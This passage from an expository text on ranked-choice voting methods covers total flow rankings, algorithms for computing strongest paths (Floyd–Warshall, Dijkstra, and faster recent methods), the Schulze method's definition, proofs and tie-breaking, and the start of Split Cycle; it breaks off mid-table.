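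All these alternatives need more than the order of the wins by strength. Raising p's margin over q from 10 to 20 keeps this order, but the sum then puts p ahead of q by 20 to 14 and elects p. With the length penalty, lowering r's margin over p from 6 to 2 also keeps the order but elects p, because the return path from p to r then wins by 4 to 2. A milder penalty could use length only to separate paths of equal strength. This needs only the order, but it fails when all three wins are equal, because each direct win is then ahead of its longer return path and nobody is left undefeated.

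Adding support is more reasonable for breaking a cycle than for rating a path. Goto and colleagues score the removal of a win by adding the support for the remaining wins to the number of voters who opposed the removed one. In the cycle a→c→b→a, the three wins have 14, 15 and 13 supporters. Removing b→a scores 14 + 15 + 8 = 37, against 35 for removing a→c and 33 for removing c→b. They show that removing the weakest win always gives the highest score, so for a single cycle, adding support and looking for the weakest link select the same win.

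The two approaches can give different results when cycles overlap. In the 21-voter example, removing a→c (margin 7) eliminates all three cycles, as does removing both b→a (margin 5) and d→a (margin 1). The Kemeny–Young method removes b→a and d→a because their combined margin of 6 is less than 7.

### Total flow over all paths

Even if the weakest win is the right rating for one path, S(x,y) ignores every path except the best. An alternative is to combine the paths by treating each win as a pipe whose capacity is its margin, and measuring how much can flow from x to y through all the pipes at once. In a sports competition, with the number of matches won as the capacity, this *total flow* is the largest number of winning chains from one team to another that share no matches.

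Gvozdik proposed ranking by total flow in 1987, and Belkin and Gvozdik developed the idea in 1989. Both papers appeared only in Russian. Bubboloni and Gori later rediscovered the method independently and called it the *flow network method*. It puts x ahead of y if more can flow from x to y than from y to x.

In the 21-voter example, with margins as capacities, 5 units can flow from c to a through b, and 1 more through d. The path c→d→b→a adds nothing because b→a is already at capacity. The total is 6, compared with 7 from a to c, so a stays ahead of c. The other pairs are also ordered as they are by strongest paths, with d ahead of all the others.

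Total flow obeys the same inequality for joined paths, so it doesn't create new cycles either. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the total flow from x to z equals the smallest total capacity that one must remove to cut every path from x to z. Consider a minimum cut. If y is on x's side, the cut also separates y from z, so its capacity is at least the flow from y to z. If y is on z's side, the cut separates x from y, so its capacity is at least the flow from x to y.

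Bubboloni and Gori argue that counting the weaker paths as well as the strongest one is more appropriate in many settings. In their three-team example, C won two matches and lost one, A won two and lost two, and B won one and lost two. Total flow ranks them C, A, B, while strongest paths based on the same raw counts leave all three level. Strongest paths based on margins put C ahead of B but leave A level with both. The example is a good argument for using flow in a mid-season league table when some teams have played more matches than others.

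One of the method's several drawbacks for elections is that it depends on the sizes of the wins. In the 21-voter example, adding 2 to every margin except the largest changed the Kemeny–Young winner. The same change moves c ahead of a under this method, because the flow from c to a rises to 10 while the flow from a to c rises only to 9.

The choice between margins and raw counts as capacities also matters, even when all ballots are complete. With raw counts in the original example, 31 units can flow from c to a and 29 from a to c, so c is again ahead. Bubboloni and Gori prove that when every pair of candidates has the same total number of votes, the flow from x to y minus the flow from y to x equals x's row total in the table of head-to-head counts minus y's. The method then gives the same ranking as the Borda count, which awards a candidate one point for each rival ranked below them on each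 ballot.

With raw counts, total flow can fail to select a Condorcet winner. If three voters rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a, then a beats both rivals by 3 to 2. But only 3 units can flow from a to b, while 4 can flow from b to a, 2 directly and 2 through c. Margins avoid this problem because a Condorcet winner has no losses, so no flow can reach it.

Parallel paths cause trouble with margins too. *Comparison games and ranking of players* (Bubboloni and Moretti, 2026) considers any number of separate two-step paths from one point to another, each with capacity 1. The strongest path always has strength 1, but the total flow grows with every path added. In a sports league, each extra path consists of different matches and is arguably new evidence, but in an election, somebody can create extra paths by nominating near-copies of a candidate, and all of those paths come from the same voters.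 Suppose that y beats x by 4, x beats m by 2, and m beats y by 2. Then y is ahead of x by 4 to 2 in both strongest-path strength and total flow. If two copies of m enter, with the same margins against x and y and ties among m and its copies, the total flow from x to y rises to 6 and x moves ahead of y on that measure, while S(x,y) is still 2.

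## Computing and checking the strongest paths

Comparing every path between two candidates x and y is easy with four candidates but quickly becomes impractical as the number grows. With 10 candidates, 109,601 sequences start at x, end at y and repeat no candidate. With 20, there are more than 17 quadrillion. Many of these sequences contain a loss and so aren't majority paths, but far too many remain to compare one by one.

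The Floyd–Warshall algorithm finds S(x,y) for every pair of candidates at once, without listing every path. It repeats one small calculation m(m − 1)(m − 2) times, where m is the number of candidates, so it needs 24 calculations for 4 candidates, 720 for 10 and 6,840 for 20. Robert Floyd and Stephen Warshall published the algorithm in 1962 for related problems about paths, and Schulze uses it to define the standard implementation of his method.

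### The Floyd–Warshall procedure

Start with a table that holds the margin of every win and a 0 for every other pair. Then take the candidates one at a time as the *intermediate* candidate, i. For each pair of other candidates, j and k, check whether going from j to i and then from i to k is stronger than the best path from j to k so far:

new S(j,k) = the larger of S(j,k) and the smaller of S(j,i) and S(i,k)

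In the 21-voter example, the table starts with the six wins: d→b 17, c→b 9, a→c 7, b→a 5, c→d 3 and d→a 1. Eight of the 24 calculations then improve an entry.

| Intermediate | Entries that improve |
|---|---|
| a | b to c: 0 → 5; d to c: 0 → 1 |
| b | c to a: 0 → 5; d to a: 1 → 5; d to c: 1 → 5 |
| c | a to b: 0 → 7; a to d: 0 → 3; b to d: 0 → 3 |
| d | none |

The entry from d to c shows how the procedure finds longer paths by joining only two entries at a time. The first round sets this entry to 1, the strength of the path d→a→c. The second round joins the entry from d to b (17) to the entry from b to c, which the first round raised to 5 through a. The entry from d to c therefore rises to 5, the strength of the three-win path d→b→a→c.

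The final table gives the strength of the strongest path from the row's candidate to the column's candidate:

| S | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| b | 5 | – | 5 | 3 |
| c | 5 | 9 | – | 3 |
| d | 5 | 17 | 5 | – |

One round per candidate is enough. After the rounds for a and b, each entry in the table is the strength of the strongest path that passes through no candidates other than a and b. The round for c adds the paths that also pass through c. Any such path splits at c into two pieces, and neither has c in its interior, so the table already holds the best strength for each piece. If joining the pieces produces a loop, we can cut it out as before. After the last round, paths can pass through any candidate, so each entry is the strength of the strongest path overall.

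### The order of the loops

In a program, the procedure takes a few lines:

```
for each intermediate i
    for each start j other than i
        for each end k other than i and j
            S[j,k] = max(S[j,k], min(S[j,i], S[i,k]))
```

The loop over intermediates has to be the outermost one. Schulze writes that this "cannot be stressed frequently enough", and *Incorrect implementations of the Floyd–Warshall algorithm give correct solutions after three repeats* (2019) describes misordered loops as a common mistake. If the loop over intermediates is innermost, the program tries every intermediate for one pair and never revisits that pair, even though the entries it relied on may improve later.

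This can produce a wrong result in the 21-voter example. Suppose the program lists the candidates in the order d, c, b, a, so that it computes S(d,c) first. Going through b doesn't help, because the program hasn't yet found the path from b to c. Going through a gives only 1, because the program hasn't yet found the stronger path from d to a. It therefore records S(d,c) = 1 instead of 5, and later S(b,d) = 0 instead of 3. Since S(c,d) = 3, c seems to be ahead of d, while d is still ahead of a and a is ahead of c. Candidate b is behind all three, so every candidate is behind at least one other, which can't happen with the correct strengths.

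The same faulty program produces the correct table if it lists the candidates alphabetically, so a programmer who tests it on this example might miss the error. The winner of a real election could then depend on the order in which someone typed the names. A useful test is to shuffle the candidates and see whether any strength changes.

The 2019 paper proves that running the faulty loops three times in a row also corrects the result. Some inputs need all three passes. The proof is about shortest paths, but it also applies to strongest paths, because we can give every win a length so that it is longer than any whole chain of stronger wins. The shortest path is then always a strongest path, and the two calculations match step by step.

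### Recovering the path itself

The table stores only the strengths of the paths, so the program keeps a second table of *predecessors* to recover the paths themselves. For each pair j and k, this table records the candidate just before k on the best path found so far from j to k. At the start, that candidate is j. Whenever a detour through i improves the strength for j and k, the new path ends with the path from i to k, so the program copies the predecessor recorded for i and k.

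We then read the path from b to d backward. The predecessor of d on this path is c. On the path from b to c, the predecessor of c is a, and on the path from b to a, the predecessor of a is b. The full path is b→a→c→d, with margins of 5, 7 and 3.

### Testing one candidate

Under the Schulze method, a candidate x wins if no rival y has a path to x that is stronger than every path from x to y. Checking whether x wins therefore requires only the strengths of the strongest paths that start or end at x. Edsger Dijkstra's 1959 procedure for shortest paths, adapted to measure a path by its weakest link, finds these strengths without filling in the rest of the table.

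To find the strongest paths from d in the 21-voter example:

1. Give each rival a provisional strength equal to d's margin over them, or 0 if d doesn't beat them. This gives b 17, a 1 and c 0.
2. Settle the rival with the highest provisional strength, which is b at 17. Since b beats a by 5, going through b raises a from 1 to 5.
3. Settle the highest of the remaining rivals, which is a at 5. Since a beats c by 7, going through a raises c from 0 to 5.
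4. Settle c at 5.

Once the strength for b is settled, it never needs revision, because any other path to b must first pass through a rival whose provisional strength is no higher than b's, and extending a path can't make it stronger.

Repeating the procedure with all the arrows reversed gives the strongest paths *to* d. The only candidate that beats d is c, by 3. Going back from c to a, and then from a to b, gives 3 for a and b too. Candidate d passes the test because it reaches a, b and c with strengths of 5, 17 and 5, while each of them reaches d with a strength of 3.

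The search in each direction settles every rival once and scans at most m candidates each time, so its running time is proportional to m². Arora and colleagues point out that no special data structure is needed, because a plain scan for the highest provisional strength is fast enough when every pair of candidates has a margin. With 1,000 candidates, m² is a million, compared with a billion for m³.

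Schulze suggests testing the Minimax winner first, since in random simulations this candidate is nearly always also a Schulze winner. Each test also eliminates every rival found to be behind the tested candidate. He expects finding all the winners to take time proportional to m² on average in such simulations, although some elections can take longer.

Split Cycle needs only the first half of the test, because it compares a candidate's direct losses with the paths leading back from that candidate. Here d loses only to c, by 3, and Split Cycle discards that loss because S(d,c) = 5 is larger.

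### Checking a result without repeating the calculation

Anyone with the table of margins can verify that d is ahead of a by checking two facts, without running a program or trusting someone else's.

The first is that d has a path to a of strength at least 5. The path d→b→a proves this, because its margins are 17 and 5.

We can show that a has no path to d of strength 5 or more by dividing the candidates into two groups, with a, b and c in the first and d in the second. Every path from a to d must cross from the first group to the second. The only win that does so is c→d, with a margin of 3, so no path from a to d can be stronger than 3.

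In general, a path proves that S(x,y) is at least t. A division with y on one side and x on the other proves that S(y,x) is less than t if every win from y's side to x's side is weaker than t. Schulze notes that checking a path takes time proportional to m and checking a division takes time proportional to m². With 100 candidates, the path has at most 99 wins, and the division involves at most 2,500 pairs.

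Whenever the claim is true, a suitable division exists, and we can find it easily by starting a group with y and repeatedly adding every candidate whom someone in the group beats by t or more. For y = a and t = 5, this adds c (whom a beats by 7) and then b (whom c beats by 9), and it stops there because nobody in the group beats d by 5 or more. If the group had grown to include d, there would be a path from a to d of strength 5 or more, and the claim would be false.

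By the same reasoning, S(y,x) equals the smallest value, over all divisions, of the strongest win across the division. No path from y to x can be stronger than the strongest win across any division. Growing the group from y using only wins stronger than S(y,x) gives a division that achieves equality. This result is the counterpart of the max-flow min-cut theorem for strongest paths, with the strongest win across the cut in place of the total capacity.

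One path and one division are sometimes enough to prove who won an election. In the 21-voter example, the path d→b→a→c has margins of 17, 5 and 7, so d reaches each rival with a strength of at least 5. The division between d and the rest shows that no rival reaches d with a strength above 3. d is therefore ahead of every rival, and a voter can verify this by looking up five of the six margins. Larger elections may need several divisions, but m − 1 wins are enough to display a strongest path from one candidate to every rival, because these paths can share their first steps.

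These proofs start from the margins, so they can't reveal a miscounted ballot. Each also covers only one election's result, whereas a verified program comes with a proof that covers every possible input. Schulze lists papers since 2017, by Pattinson, Ghale, Tiwari and others, that verify his method in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

### Faster algorithms

For an election with a few dozen candidates, Floyd–Warshall is fast enough on any computer. Researchers have still looked for faster algorithms, both to handle very large sets of candidates and because the problem is interesting in itself. The running times below leave out constant factors and assume the table of margins is already available.

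Duan and Pettie showed in 2009 that fast matrix multiplication can speed up the calculation of the full table of strongest paths, to time m^((3+ω)/2). Here ω is the *matrix multiplication exponent*, meaning that two m × m matrices take roughly time m^ω to multiply. For several years the best bound on ω was about 2.37, which gives m^2.69 for strongest paths. In October 2026, OpenAI proved that ω is at most 9/4, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) then gave an explicit algorithm with the same bound. This lowers the time for strongest paths to m^2.625. The improvement is theoretical for now, because the large overheads of such algorithms tend to make them slower than Floyd–Warshall on any realistic election.

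How much further this can go is less clear than it seemed at the start of the year. In March, *Universe Reduction for APSP* (2026) showed that computing the full table takes about m^2.5 time if a well-known hypothesis holds, that no algorithm can find all the *shortest* paths in a network in time with an exponent below 3. In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm discovered by Anthropic's AI model Claude, whose exponent is 2.9995. Computing the strongest paths may still require about m^2.5 time, but this argument no longer supports that.

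The other approach avoids computing the full table, because finding a winner doesn't require every strength. *Fine-Grained Complexity and Algorithms for the Schulze Voting Method*, by Sornat, Vassilevska Williams and Xu, first presented in 2021, gives an algorithm that finds all the Schulze winners in an expected time of m² log⁴ m. It deletes wins from the weakest up and uses an elaborate data structure to track which candidates can still reach one another. The algorithm makes random choices, which affect how long it runs but not whether the answer is correct. A simpler version of successive removal, by Goto and colleagues, takes m³ log m.

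In the version of their paper published in the *Journal of Graph Algorithms and Applications* in June 2026, Arora and colleagues reduce the expected time to find one winner to m² log m with a much simpler method. They pick a candidate at random and run Dijkstra's procedure in both directions. They then keep only the candidates who are ahead of the chosen one, pick one of these at random, and repeat until nobody is ahead. The last candidate chosen is a winner. Being ahead is transitive, so anyone ahead of that candidate would also have been ahead of all the earlier choices and would still be in the running.

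In the 21-voter example, suppose the first choice is c. Candidate a is ahead of c by 7 to 5, and d is ahead of c by 5 to 3, while b is behind and drops out. If the next choice is a, only d is ahead of a, by 5 to 3, so d wins. With 1,000 candidates, the method needs about seven rounds on average, even in the worst kind of election.

Eliminated candidates must stay in the graph, because the strongest paths between the others may pass through them. If we deleted b after the first round, d would lose the path d→b→a, leaving only its direct win over a by 1. The path a→c→d has strength 3, so a would win instead. Arora and colleagues give a similar example to explain why shrinking the graph can't reduce the computation in later rounds. This limitation leads to the factor of log m.

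| Task | Running time | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Every strength | m³ | Floyd–Warshall |
| Every strength | m^2.625 | Fast matrix multiplication |
| Test one candidate | m² | Dijkstra's procedure, in both directions |
| Find one winner | m² log m, expected | Arora and colleagues |
| Find all k tied winners | k m² log m, expected | Arora and colleagues |
| Find all winners | m² log⁴ m, expected | Sornat and colleagues |

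Finding one winner can't be made much faster, since the table of margins alone has about m² entries. When many candidates tie for first place, the older algorithm has the better guarantee. Neither algorithm ranks all the candidates. The fastest deterministic method that Arora and colleagues know of is still to compute every strength.

To run these procedures with ratios or winning votes, Sornat and colleagues suggest numbering the contests from weakest to strongest and using these numbers in place of margins.

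### The cost of counting the ballots

In most elections, turning the ballots into margins takes more work than finding the paths. With m candidates, n complete ballots contain nm(m − 1)/2 comparisons, which exceeds the m(m − 1)(m − 2) calculations of Floyd–Warshall whenever n is greater than 2(m − 2). With 10 candidates and 10,000 voters, the count takes 450,000 comparisons, while finding the paths takes 720 calculations. The count is easy to divide, because each polling place can make its own table and officials can add the tables together.

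Sornat and colleagues also found a faster way to count, again using matrix multiplication. With the new bound on ω, it takes about n × m^1.625 time instead of n × m² when there are at least as many voters as candidates. If the two numbers are similar, as when a group elects one of its own members, counting takes about m^2.625 time, still much more than the m² log m needed to find a winner afterward.

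Sornat and colleagues give evidence that finding the winner from the ballots without computing the margins wouldn't help much. They start from *Dominating Pairs*, the problem of deciding, given two lists of r points with r coordinates each, whether some point in the first list is at most as large as some point in the second in every coordinate. They turn each point into a candidate and each coordinate into a voter, who ranks the points from smallest to largest by that coordinate. The question then becomes whether all of these voters prefer some candidate from the first list to some candidate from the second. They then add two more candidates and enough voters to make 10r − 2 in total, so that one of the added candidates wins under the Schulze method exactly when no such pair exists.

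An algorithm that could test a single candidate directly from the ballots in substantially less than m^2.5 time could therefore be used to solve Dominating Pairs equally fast, which nobody had managed in 30 years when they wrote. This is a reasonable ground for doubting that such an algorithm exists, but it deserves less confidence now that Alman and Vassilevska Williams have overturned several similar assumptions about other problems.

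Faster path-finding makes the most difference when the table of comparisons already exists. Arora and colleagues mention sports such as basketball, where the scores of a round-robin season form such a table, and computer experiments on artificial elections.

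## Comparing the strongest paths in both directions: the Schulze method

Once we have the strengths of the strongest paths, the Schulze method compares them in both directions for each pair of candidates. Candidate x defeats y if S(x,y) is greater than S(y,x). The winners are the candidates whom nobody defeats.

The 21-voter example gives six comparisons:

| Pair | Strongest paths | Defeat | Head-to-head win |
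|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | S(a,b) = 7, S(b,a) = 5 | a defeats b | b, by 5 |
| a, c | S(a,c) = 7, S(c,a) = 5 | a defeats c | a, by 7 |
| a, d | S(a,d) = 3, S(d,a) = 5 | d defeats a | d, by 1 |
| b, c | S(b,c) = 5, S(c,b) = 9 | c defeats b | c, by 9 |
| b, d | S(b,d) = 3, S(d,b) = 17 | d defeats b | d, by 17 |
| c, d | S(c,d) = 3, S(d,c) = 5 | d defeats c | c, by 3 |

Nobody defeats d, so d is the only winner. The defeats also put the other candidates in order: a, then c, then b.

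Two of the six defeats reverse the head-to-head result. Candidate c beats d by 3 head-to-head, but d defeats c because the path d→b→a→c has strength 5, while c's strongest path to d is its direct win, with strength 3. Similarly, b beats a by 5, but a defeats b through the stronger path a→c→b. Holliday and Pacuit reject defeats like these, in which the defeating candidate has no direct win.

The comparison must be strict, because if equal strengths counted as a defeat, two candidates could eliminate each other and leave nobody to elect. *Navigating the Complexity Landscape of Nominee Selection in Schulze Voting* (2026) states the equivalent condition that x wins if S(x,y) is at least as large as S(y,x) for every rival y.

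Markus Schulze proposed the method in 1997. The first public discussion took place on the Election-Methods mailing list in 1997 and 1998, and Goto and colleagues trace the first description to a 1997 post there called "Condorcet Sub-Cycle Rule". Schulze published the method in *Voting Matters* in 2003 and in *Social Choice and Welfare* in 2011. Others have suggested names such as "beatpath" and "path voting", but Schulze objects that these describe only one way of calculating the result.

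### Why there is always a winner

Schulze defeats are *transitive*: if x defeats y and y defeats z, then x defeats z. They therefore can't form a cycle, as wins can. The proof of transitivity uses only the inequality for joined paths, that S(x,z) is at least the smaller of S(x,y) and S(y,z).

Suppose that x defeats y and y defeats z, so S(x,y) > S(y,x) and S(y,z) > S(z,y). We need to show that S(x,z) > S(z,x). The two cases are S(x,y) ≥ S(y,z) and S(x,y) < S(y,z).

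*Case 1: S(x,y) is at least S(y,z).* Joining the path from x to y with the path from y to z shows that S(x,z) is at least S(y,z). For the other direction, consider going from z to y through x. The inequality says that S(z,y) is at least the smaller of S(z,x) and S(x,y). But S(x,y) is larger than S(z,y), since S(x,y) ≥ S(y,z) > S(z,y). So the smaller of the two must be S(z,x), and S(z,x) is at most S(z,y). Together:

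S(z,x) ≤ S(z,y) < S(y,z) ≤ S(x,z)

*Case 2: S(x,y) is less than S(y,z).* Now joining the two paths shows that S(x,z) is at least S(x,y). This time, consider going from y to x through z. S(y,x) is at least the smaller of S(y,z) and S(z,x). Since S(y,z) > S(x,y) > S(y,x), the smaller must be S(z,x), so S(z,x) is at most S(y,x). Together:

S(z,x) ≤ S(y,x) < S(x,y) ≤ S(x,z)

In both cases x defeats z. The 21-voter example falls under the second case, since d defeats a by 5 to 3 and a defeats c by 7 to 5. Therefore S(d,c) is at least 5 and S(c,d) is at most 3, so d must defeat c even though c won their direct contest.

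We can find a winner by starting with any candidate and repeatedly moving to someone who defeats the current one. By transitivity, each new candidate defeats all the earlier ones, so the search never returns to anyone. Since there are finitely many candidates, the search must stop, and it can stop only at a candidate whom nobody defeats.

The same search shows that every losing candidate loses to at least one *winner*. If there is only one winner, that candidate therefore defeats all the others.

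### Partial rankings

The defeats don't always produce a complete order. Schulze takes an example with nine voters from a 1926 book by Hoag and Hallett:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | a, b, c, d |
| 2 | c, b, d, a |
| 2 | d, a, b, c |
| 2 | d, b, c, a |

Here b beats c by 5 and d beats a by 3. The other four wins (a→b, a→c, b→d and c→d) all have a margin of 1. Every candidate has a path to every other, and the strongest path has strength 1 in every case except S(b,c) = 5 and S(d,a) = 3. Comparing the strongest paths in both directions therefore gives only two defeats, b over c and d over a, so b and d both win.

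We can't turn this result into a ranking with shared places either. Candidate a is level with both b and c, so if level candidates shared a place, b and c would share one too, but b defeats c. The method therefore gives a *partial ranking*, which orders some pairs and leaves others unordered.

Two winners are possible only if some wins are equally strong or some contest is tied. Suppose neither is true and x and y both win. Then S(x,y) and S(y,x) have the same value, t. Only one win, say p→q, has strength t, so it is the weakest link on both the strongest path from x to y and the strongest path from y to x. After q, both paths use only stronger wins, so S(q,x) and S(q,y) are both above t. If S(y,q) were also above t, joining the paths from y to q and from q to x would make S(y,x) exceed t. So S(y,q) is at most t, which is less than S(q,y), and q defeats y. This contradicts the assumption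 that y wins.

Schulze proves that, for a fixed number of candidates, the share of possible elections with more than one winner tends to zero as the number of voters grows. He considers this essential in practice because a president chosen by lot would have little authority, and the losing side in a referendum settled by lot would demand another vote.

The method can leave places below first undecided even when all the margins differ. In another of his examples, with 63 voters, the margins are b→c 33, d→a 27, d→b 21, a→c 15, c→d 9 and a→b 3. The winner is d, and both a and b defeat c. The strongest path from a to b is a→c→d→b, and the strongest from b to a is b→c→d→a. Neither a nor b defeats the other, because c→d is the weakest link of both paths and gives each a strength of 9.

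### Breaking ties

For the 63-voter case, Schulze's remedy is to ignore the shared weakest link when comparing a and b. Without c→d, a still has its direct win over b by 3, while b has no path to a, so a comes second. If the two strongest paths share a weakest link again, the procedure ignores that one too. Schulze proves that the completed ranking has no cycles, even though the procedure may ignore different wins for different pairs.

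Equally strong wins need an outside tie-breaker. Schulze puts the ballots in random order and uses them one at a time. If a voter agrees with one of two equally strong wins and disagrees with the other, the first counts as stronger from then on. In the nine-voter example, b's claim against d rests on b→d, and d's only path to b is d→a→b, whose weakest link is a→b. The three voters with a, b, c, d agree with both b→d and a→b, and the two with d, b, c, a disagree with both, so their ballots settle nothing. The two with c, b, d, a favor b→d, and the two with d, a, b, c favor a→b. Whichever of these four ballots comes first decides the election, which gives b and d equal chances. (A tenth voter could also settle it, by voting b, c, d, a or d, a, b, c.)

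Drawing ballots is more complicated than drawing lots among the tied candidates, but it doesn't give a group an extra chance to win for each near-copy it nominates. If the bylaws let the chairperson break ties, the chairperson's ballot can be put first. If no ballot separates two wins, a random order of the candidates is used instead.

The Schulze method can elect a candidate who has a loss alongside the only candidate who has none, which looks like a mistake. Suppose that a ties with b, c and d, while b beats c by 6, c beats d by 4 and d beats b by 2. Only a has no losses, but the method elects both a and b because no path leads from either to the other. Schulze defends this result by noting that if every voter reversed their ballot, a would again be the only candidate without a loss. A rule that elected a alone in both elections would pick the same candidate as best and worst, which was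 one of the complaints about Minimax.

### Deleting the weakest wins

The same winners come out of a procedure that never calculates a path strength:

1. Keep the candidates in the Schwartz set, the leading group that nobody outside can reach, and discard everyone else.
2. Delete the weakest remaining win, or all of the weakest if several are equal.
3. Repeat both steps until no wins remain. The candidates who are left are the winners.

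In the 21-voter example, the cycle a→c→d→b→a keeps all four candidates in the Schwartz set at the start. The weakest win is d→a, with a margin of 1. Deleting it leaves the set unchanged because the cycle doesn't use it. The next weakest is c→d, with a margin of 3. After that win is deleted, nobody beats d, and d can still reach b, then a, then c. The Schwartz set shrinks to d, and the procedure discards the other candidates.

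Condorcet's instruction begins with the same two deletions but then also requires deleting b→a, which leaves both a and d unbeaten. The procedure above has already eliminated a by that point.

When some candidates tie in pairwise comparisons, the first step can eliminate many candidates. In February 2011, the Pirate Party in Berlin used the Schulze method to choose the top candidate on its list for the state parliament. There were seven candidates and 106 valid ballots. According to Schulze, the Smith set contained all seven, but the Schwartz set contained only Magalski, Baum and Mayer, who beat one another in a cycle. The two sets differ because Magalski tied with Wittich, one of the other four. The procedure first discards those four, then deletes Mayer's win over Magalski, the weakest of the three wins in the cycle, and elects Magalski.

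Schulze described this approach in 2003, and one of the method's alternative names, "Schwartz sequential dropping", refers to it. Goto and colleagues regarded the connection as folklore without a published proof, and published one in June 2026. Their version, *SuccessiveDicut*, starts from a graph that includes the losing side of every contest, with each arrow labeled by the number of voters who agree with it. In the 21-voter example, the first six deletions remove the losing sides, which have between 2 and 10 voters, and eliminate no candidates. The next two remove d→a, with 11 voters, and c→d, with 12. The name comes from *directed cut*, a division of the candidates into two groups where all remaining arrows between the groups point the same way. After these deletions, there is a directed cut between d and the other candidates.

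Their main theorem is that the survivors are exactly the Schulze winners. They also show that starting from the margin graph gives the same result, and that after each deletion the survivors are exactly the Schwartz set of the remaining graph. The Schulze method therefore amounts to applying the Schwartz set repeatedly, each time with a higher threshold for what counts as a win.

The proof has two main steps, which are easiest to follow on the margin graph.

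- *Nobody whom the procedure discards is a winner.* Suppose it has deleted all wins of strength t or less and now discards y. Some survivor x can still reach y, but y can't reach x. So S(x,y) is greater than t, S(y,x) is at most t, and x defeats y.
- *No final survivor defeats another.* If at any stage x could reach y but y could not reach x, the procedure would have discarded y. For two final survivors, the last paths in both directions must therefore disappear in the same deletion, which makes S(x,y) and S(y,x) equal. (If neither could reach the other to begin with, both are 0.)

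Finally, no discarded candidate defeats a survivor. If one did, that survivor would be a loser, and some winner would defeat them. But all the winners are survivors, and survivors don't defeat one another.

This procedure can safely discard candidates, unlike the random-choice algorithm of Arora and colleagues, where an eliminated candidate could still lie on an important path. When the procedure discards a candidate, no remaining win leads from that candidate back to the leading group. A path between two survivors through a discarded candidate would therefore have to use a win that the procedure had already deleted as too weak.

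Because of their theorem, Goto and colleagues read the Schulze method as a modern form of Condorcet's proposal. Condorcet distinguished a contradiction anywhere in the majority judgments from a contradiction in those that decide who is best. On this reading, the cycle among a, b and c in the 21-voter example can stay unresolved, since it affects only the lower places.

This explains why one might stop early, but not the discarding step. In the 15-voter election, deleting the smallest wins first and stopping at the first unbeaten candidate elects d, the Condorcet loser. The Schulze procedure discards d before deleting anything, then deletes c→a, the weakest win in the remaining cycle, and elects a. The quoted passages from Condorcet contain no such step, so the theorem is better evidence about the Schulze method than about what Condorcet had in mind.

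### Minimax for groups

Schulze presents his method as a slight modification of Minimax. Minimax rates each candidate by their worst loss. Schulze's method also rates groups of candidates, by the largest margin by which anyone outside the group beats anyone inside it.

In the 15-voter election, d has the best rating of any single candidate, 1, but the group of a, b and c does better because it has no losses to candidates outside the group. In the 21-voter example, d alone has a rating of 3 and every other group has a rating of at least 5, so considering groups doesn't change the result.

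Schulze's *MinMax set* contains every candidate who belongs to a group with the best rating, not counting the group of all candidates, which has no one outside it. He proves that everyone in this set defeats everyone outside it, so the winners always come from it. If the set contains only one candidate, that candidate wins under both rules. The two rules can choose different winners only when some larger group is rated at least as well as the best single candidate.

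This happens in a 30-voter election from the same paper. Candidate d beats b by 12, c beats d by 10, and b beats c by 8. Candidate a loses to d by 6 and beats c by 4. The worst losses are 6 for a, 8 for c, 10 for d and 12 for b, so Minimax elects a. But a beats none of b, c and d by more than 4, while d beats a by 6, so the Schulze winner is one of those three. It is c, because its loss to b is the weakest defeat in their cycle.

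We can describe the whole method, not just the choice of winner, in these terms. To compare x and y, we find the group with the smallest worst loss among those that include x but not y, and do the same for y with the roles reversed. The candidate whose group has the smaller worst loss defeats the other. This works because, as the check by dividing the candidates showed, S(x,y) equals the smallest possible rating of a group that contains y but not x. In the 21-voter example, the lowest rating for a group with a but not b is 5, which a has alone. The best group for b is b, c and d together, with a rating of 7. So a defeats b, despite losing their direct contest by 5.

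The case for counting groups is clearest when their members are nearly identical, such as several candidates from one party. Their contests with each other shouldn't help an outsider, but under Minimax they can. In the 30-voter election, though, b, c and d need not have anything in common except their place in a cycle. Electing c overrules the 19 voters who prefer b to c, while electing a overrules no group larger than the 18 who prefer d to a. Someone who cares only about overruling as few voters as possible still has a reason to prefer Minimax.

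### Prudence

A related requirement applies to the whole ranking. Any ranking must overrule at least one win in every majority cycle. If we rate each cycle by its weakest win and let λ be the highest such rating, then every ranking overrules some win of strength λ or more. The strictest limit a rule can always meet is therefore to overrule no win stronger than λ. Köhler proposed this standard in 1978, and Arrow and Raynaud generalized it in 1986 under the name *prudence*.

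The Schulze method is prudent. It sets aside x's win over y only if a path from y back to x is at least as strong as that win. The win and the path form a cycle in which no win is weaker than x's win over y, so x's win over y can't be stronger than λ.

In the 21-voter example, the three cycles have ratings of 5, 3 and 1, so λ is 5. Prudence requires the wins d→b (17), c→b (9) and a→c (7) to count as defeats, which rules out b and c. It doesn't rule out a or d, because their losses are all 5 or less. The Schulze ranking d, a, c, b overrules the wins b→a (5) and c→d (3).

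The Kemeny–Young method isn't prudent. In the earlier variant of the example, where every margin except the largest is 2 higher, its ranking c, d, b, a overrules a→c, a win by 9, although λ is 7. The Schulze ranking stays the same and overrules wins by 7 and 5. It is better by the standard of prudence because its largest overruled win is smaller. But its overruled margins add up to 12, so anyone who cares about the total would choose the Kemeny–Young ranking.

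Prudence alone is also a weak safeguard. In the 15-voter election, λ is 3 and d's losses are all by 1, so a prudent rule could rank d first. The Schulze method doesn't, because d has no path to any other candidate, and even a win by 1 defeats a candidate who has no path back.

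## Comparing a direct win with the strongest return path: Split Cycle

The Schulze method uses chains of wins in two ways. A chain can protect a candidate who lost a head-to-head contest, and it can eliminate a candidate who won one. Split Cycle keeps the protection but drops the elimination. Holliday and Pacuit, who proposed the rule, explain it in two steps:

1. In every majority cycle, mark the win with the smallest margin, or all such wins if several tie for smallest.
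2. After going through all the cycles, discard the marked wins. Every remaining win is a defeat.

The winners are the candidates whom nobody defeats. The 21-voter example has three cycles:

| Cycle | Margins | Weakest win |
|---|---|---|
| a→c→b→a | 7, 9, 5 | b→a |
| a→c→d→a | 7, 3, 1 | d→a |
| a→c→d→b→a | 7, 3, 17, 5 | c→d |

Discarding the wins in the last column leaves the defeats d→b, c→b and a→c. These eliminate b and c, so a and d both win, whereas the Schulze method elects only d.

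### The same rule in terms of path strength

We can also define Split Cycle without listing cycles. Candidate x defeats y if x's margin over y is positive and exceeds S(y,x), the strength of the strongest return path from y to x.

| Win | Margin | Strongest return path | Its strength | Defeat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
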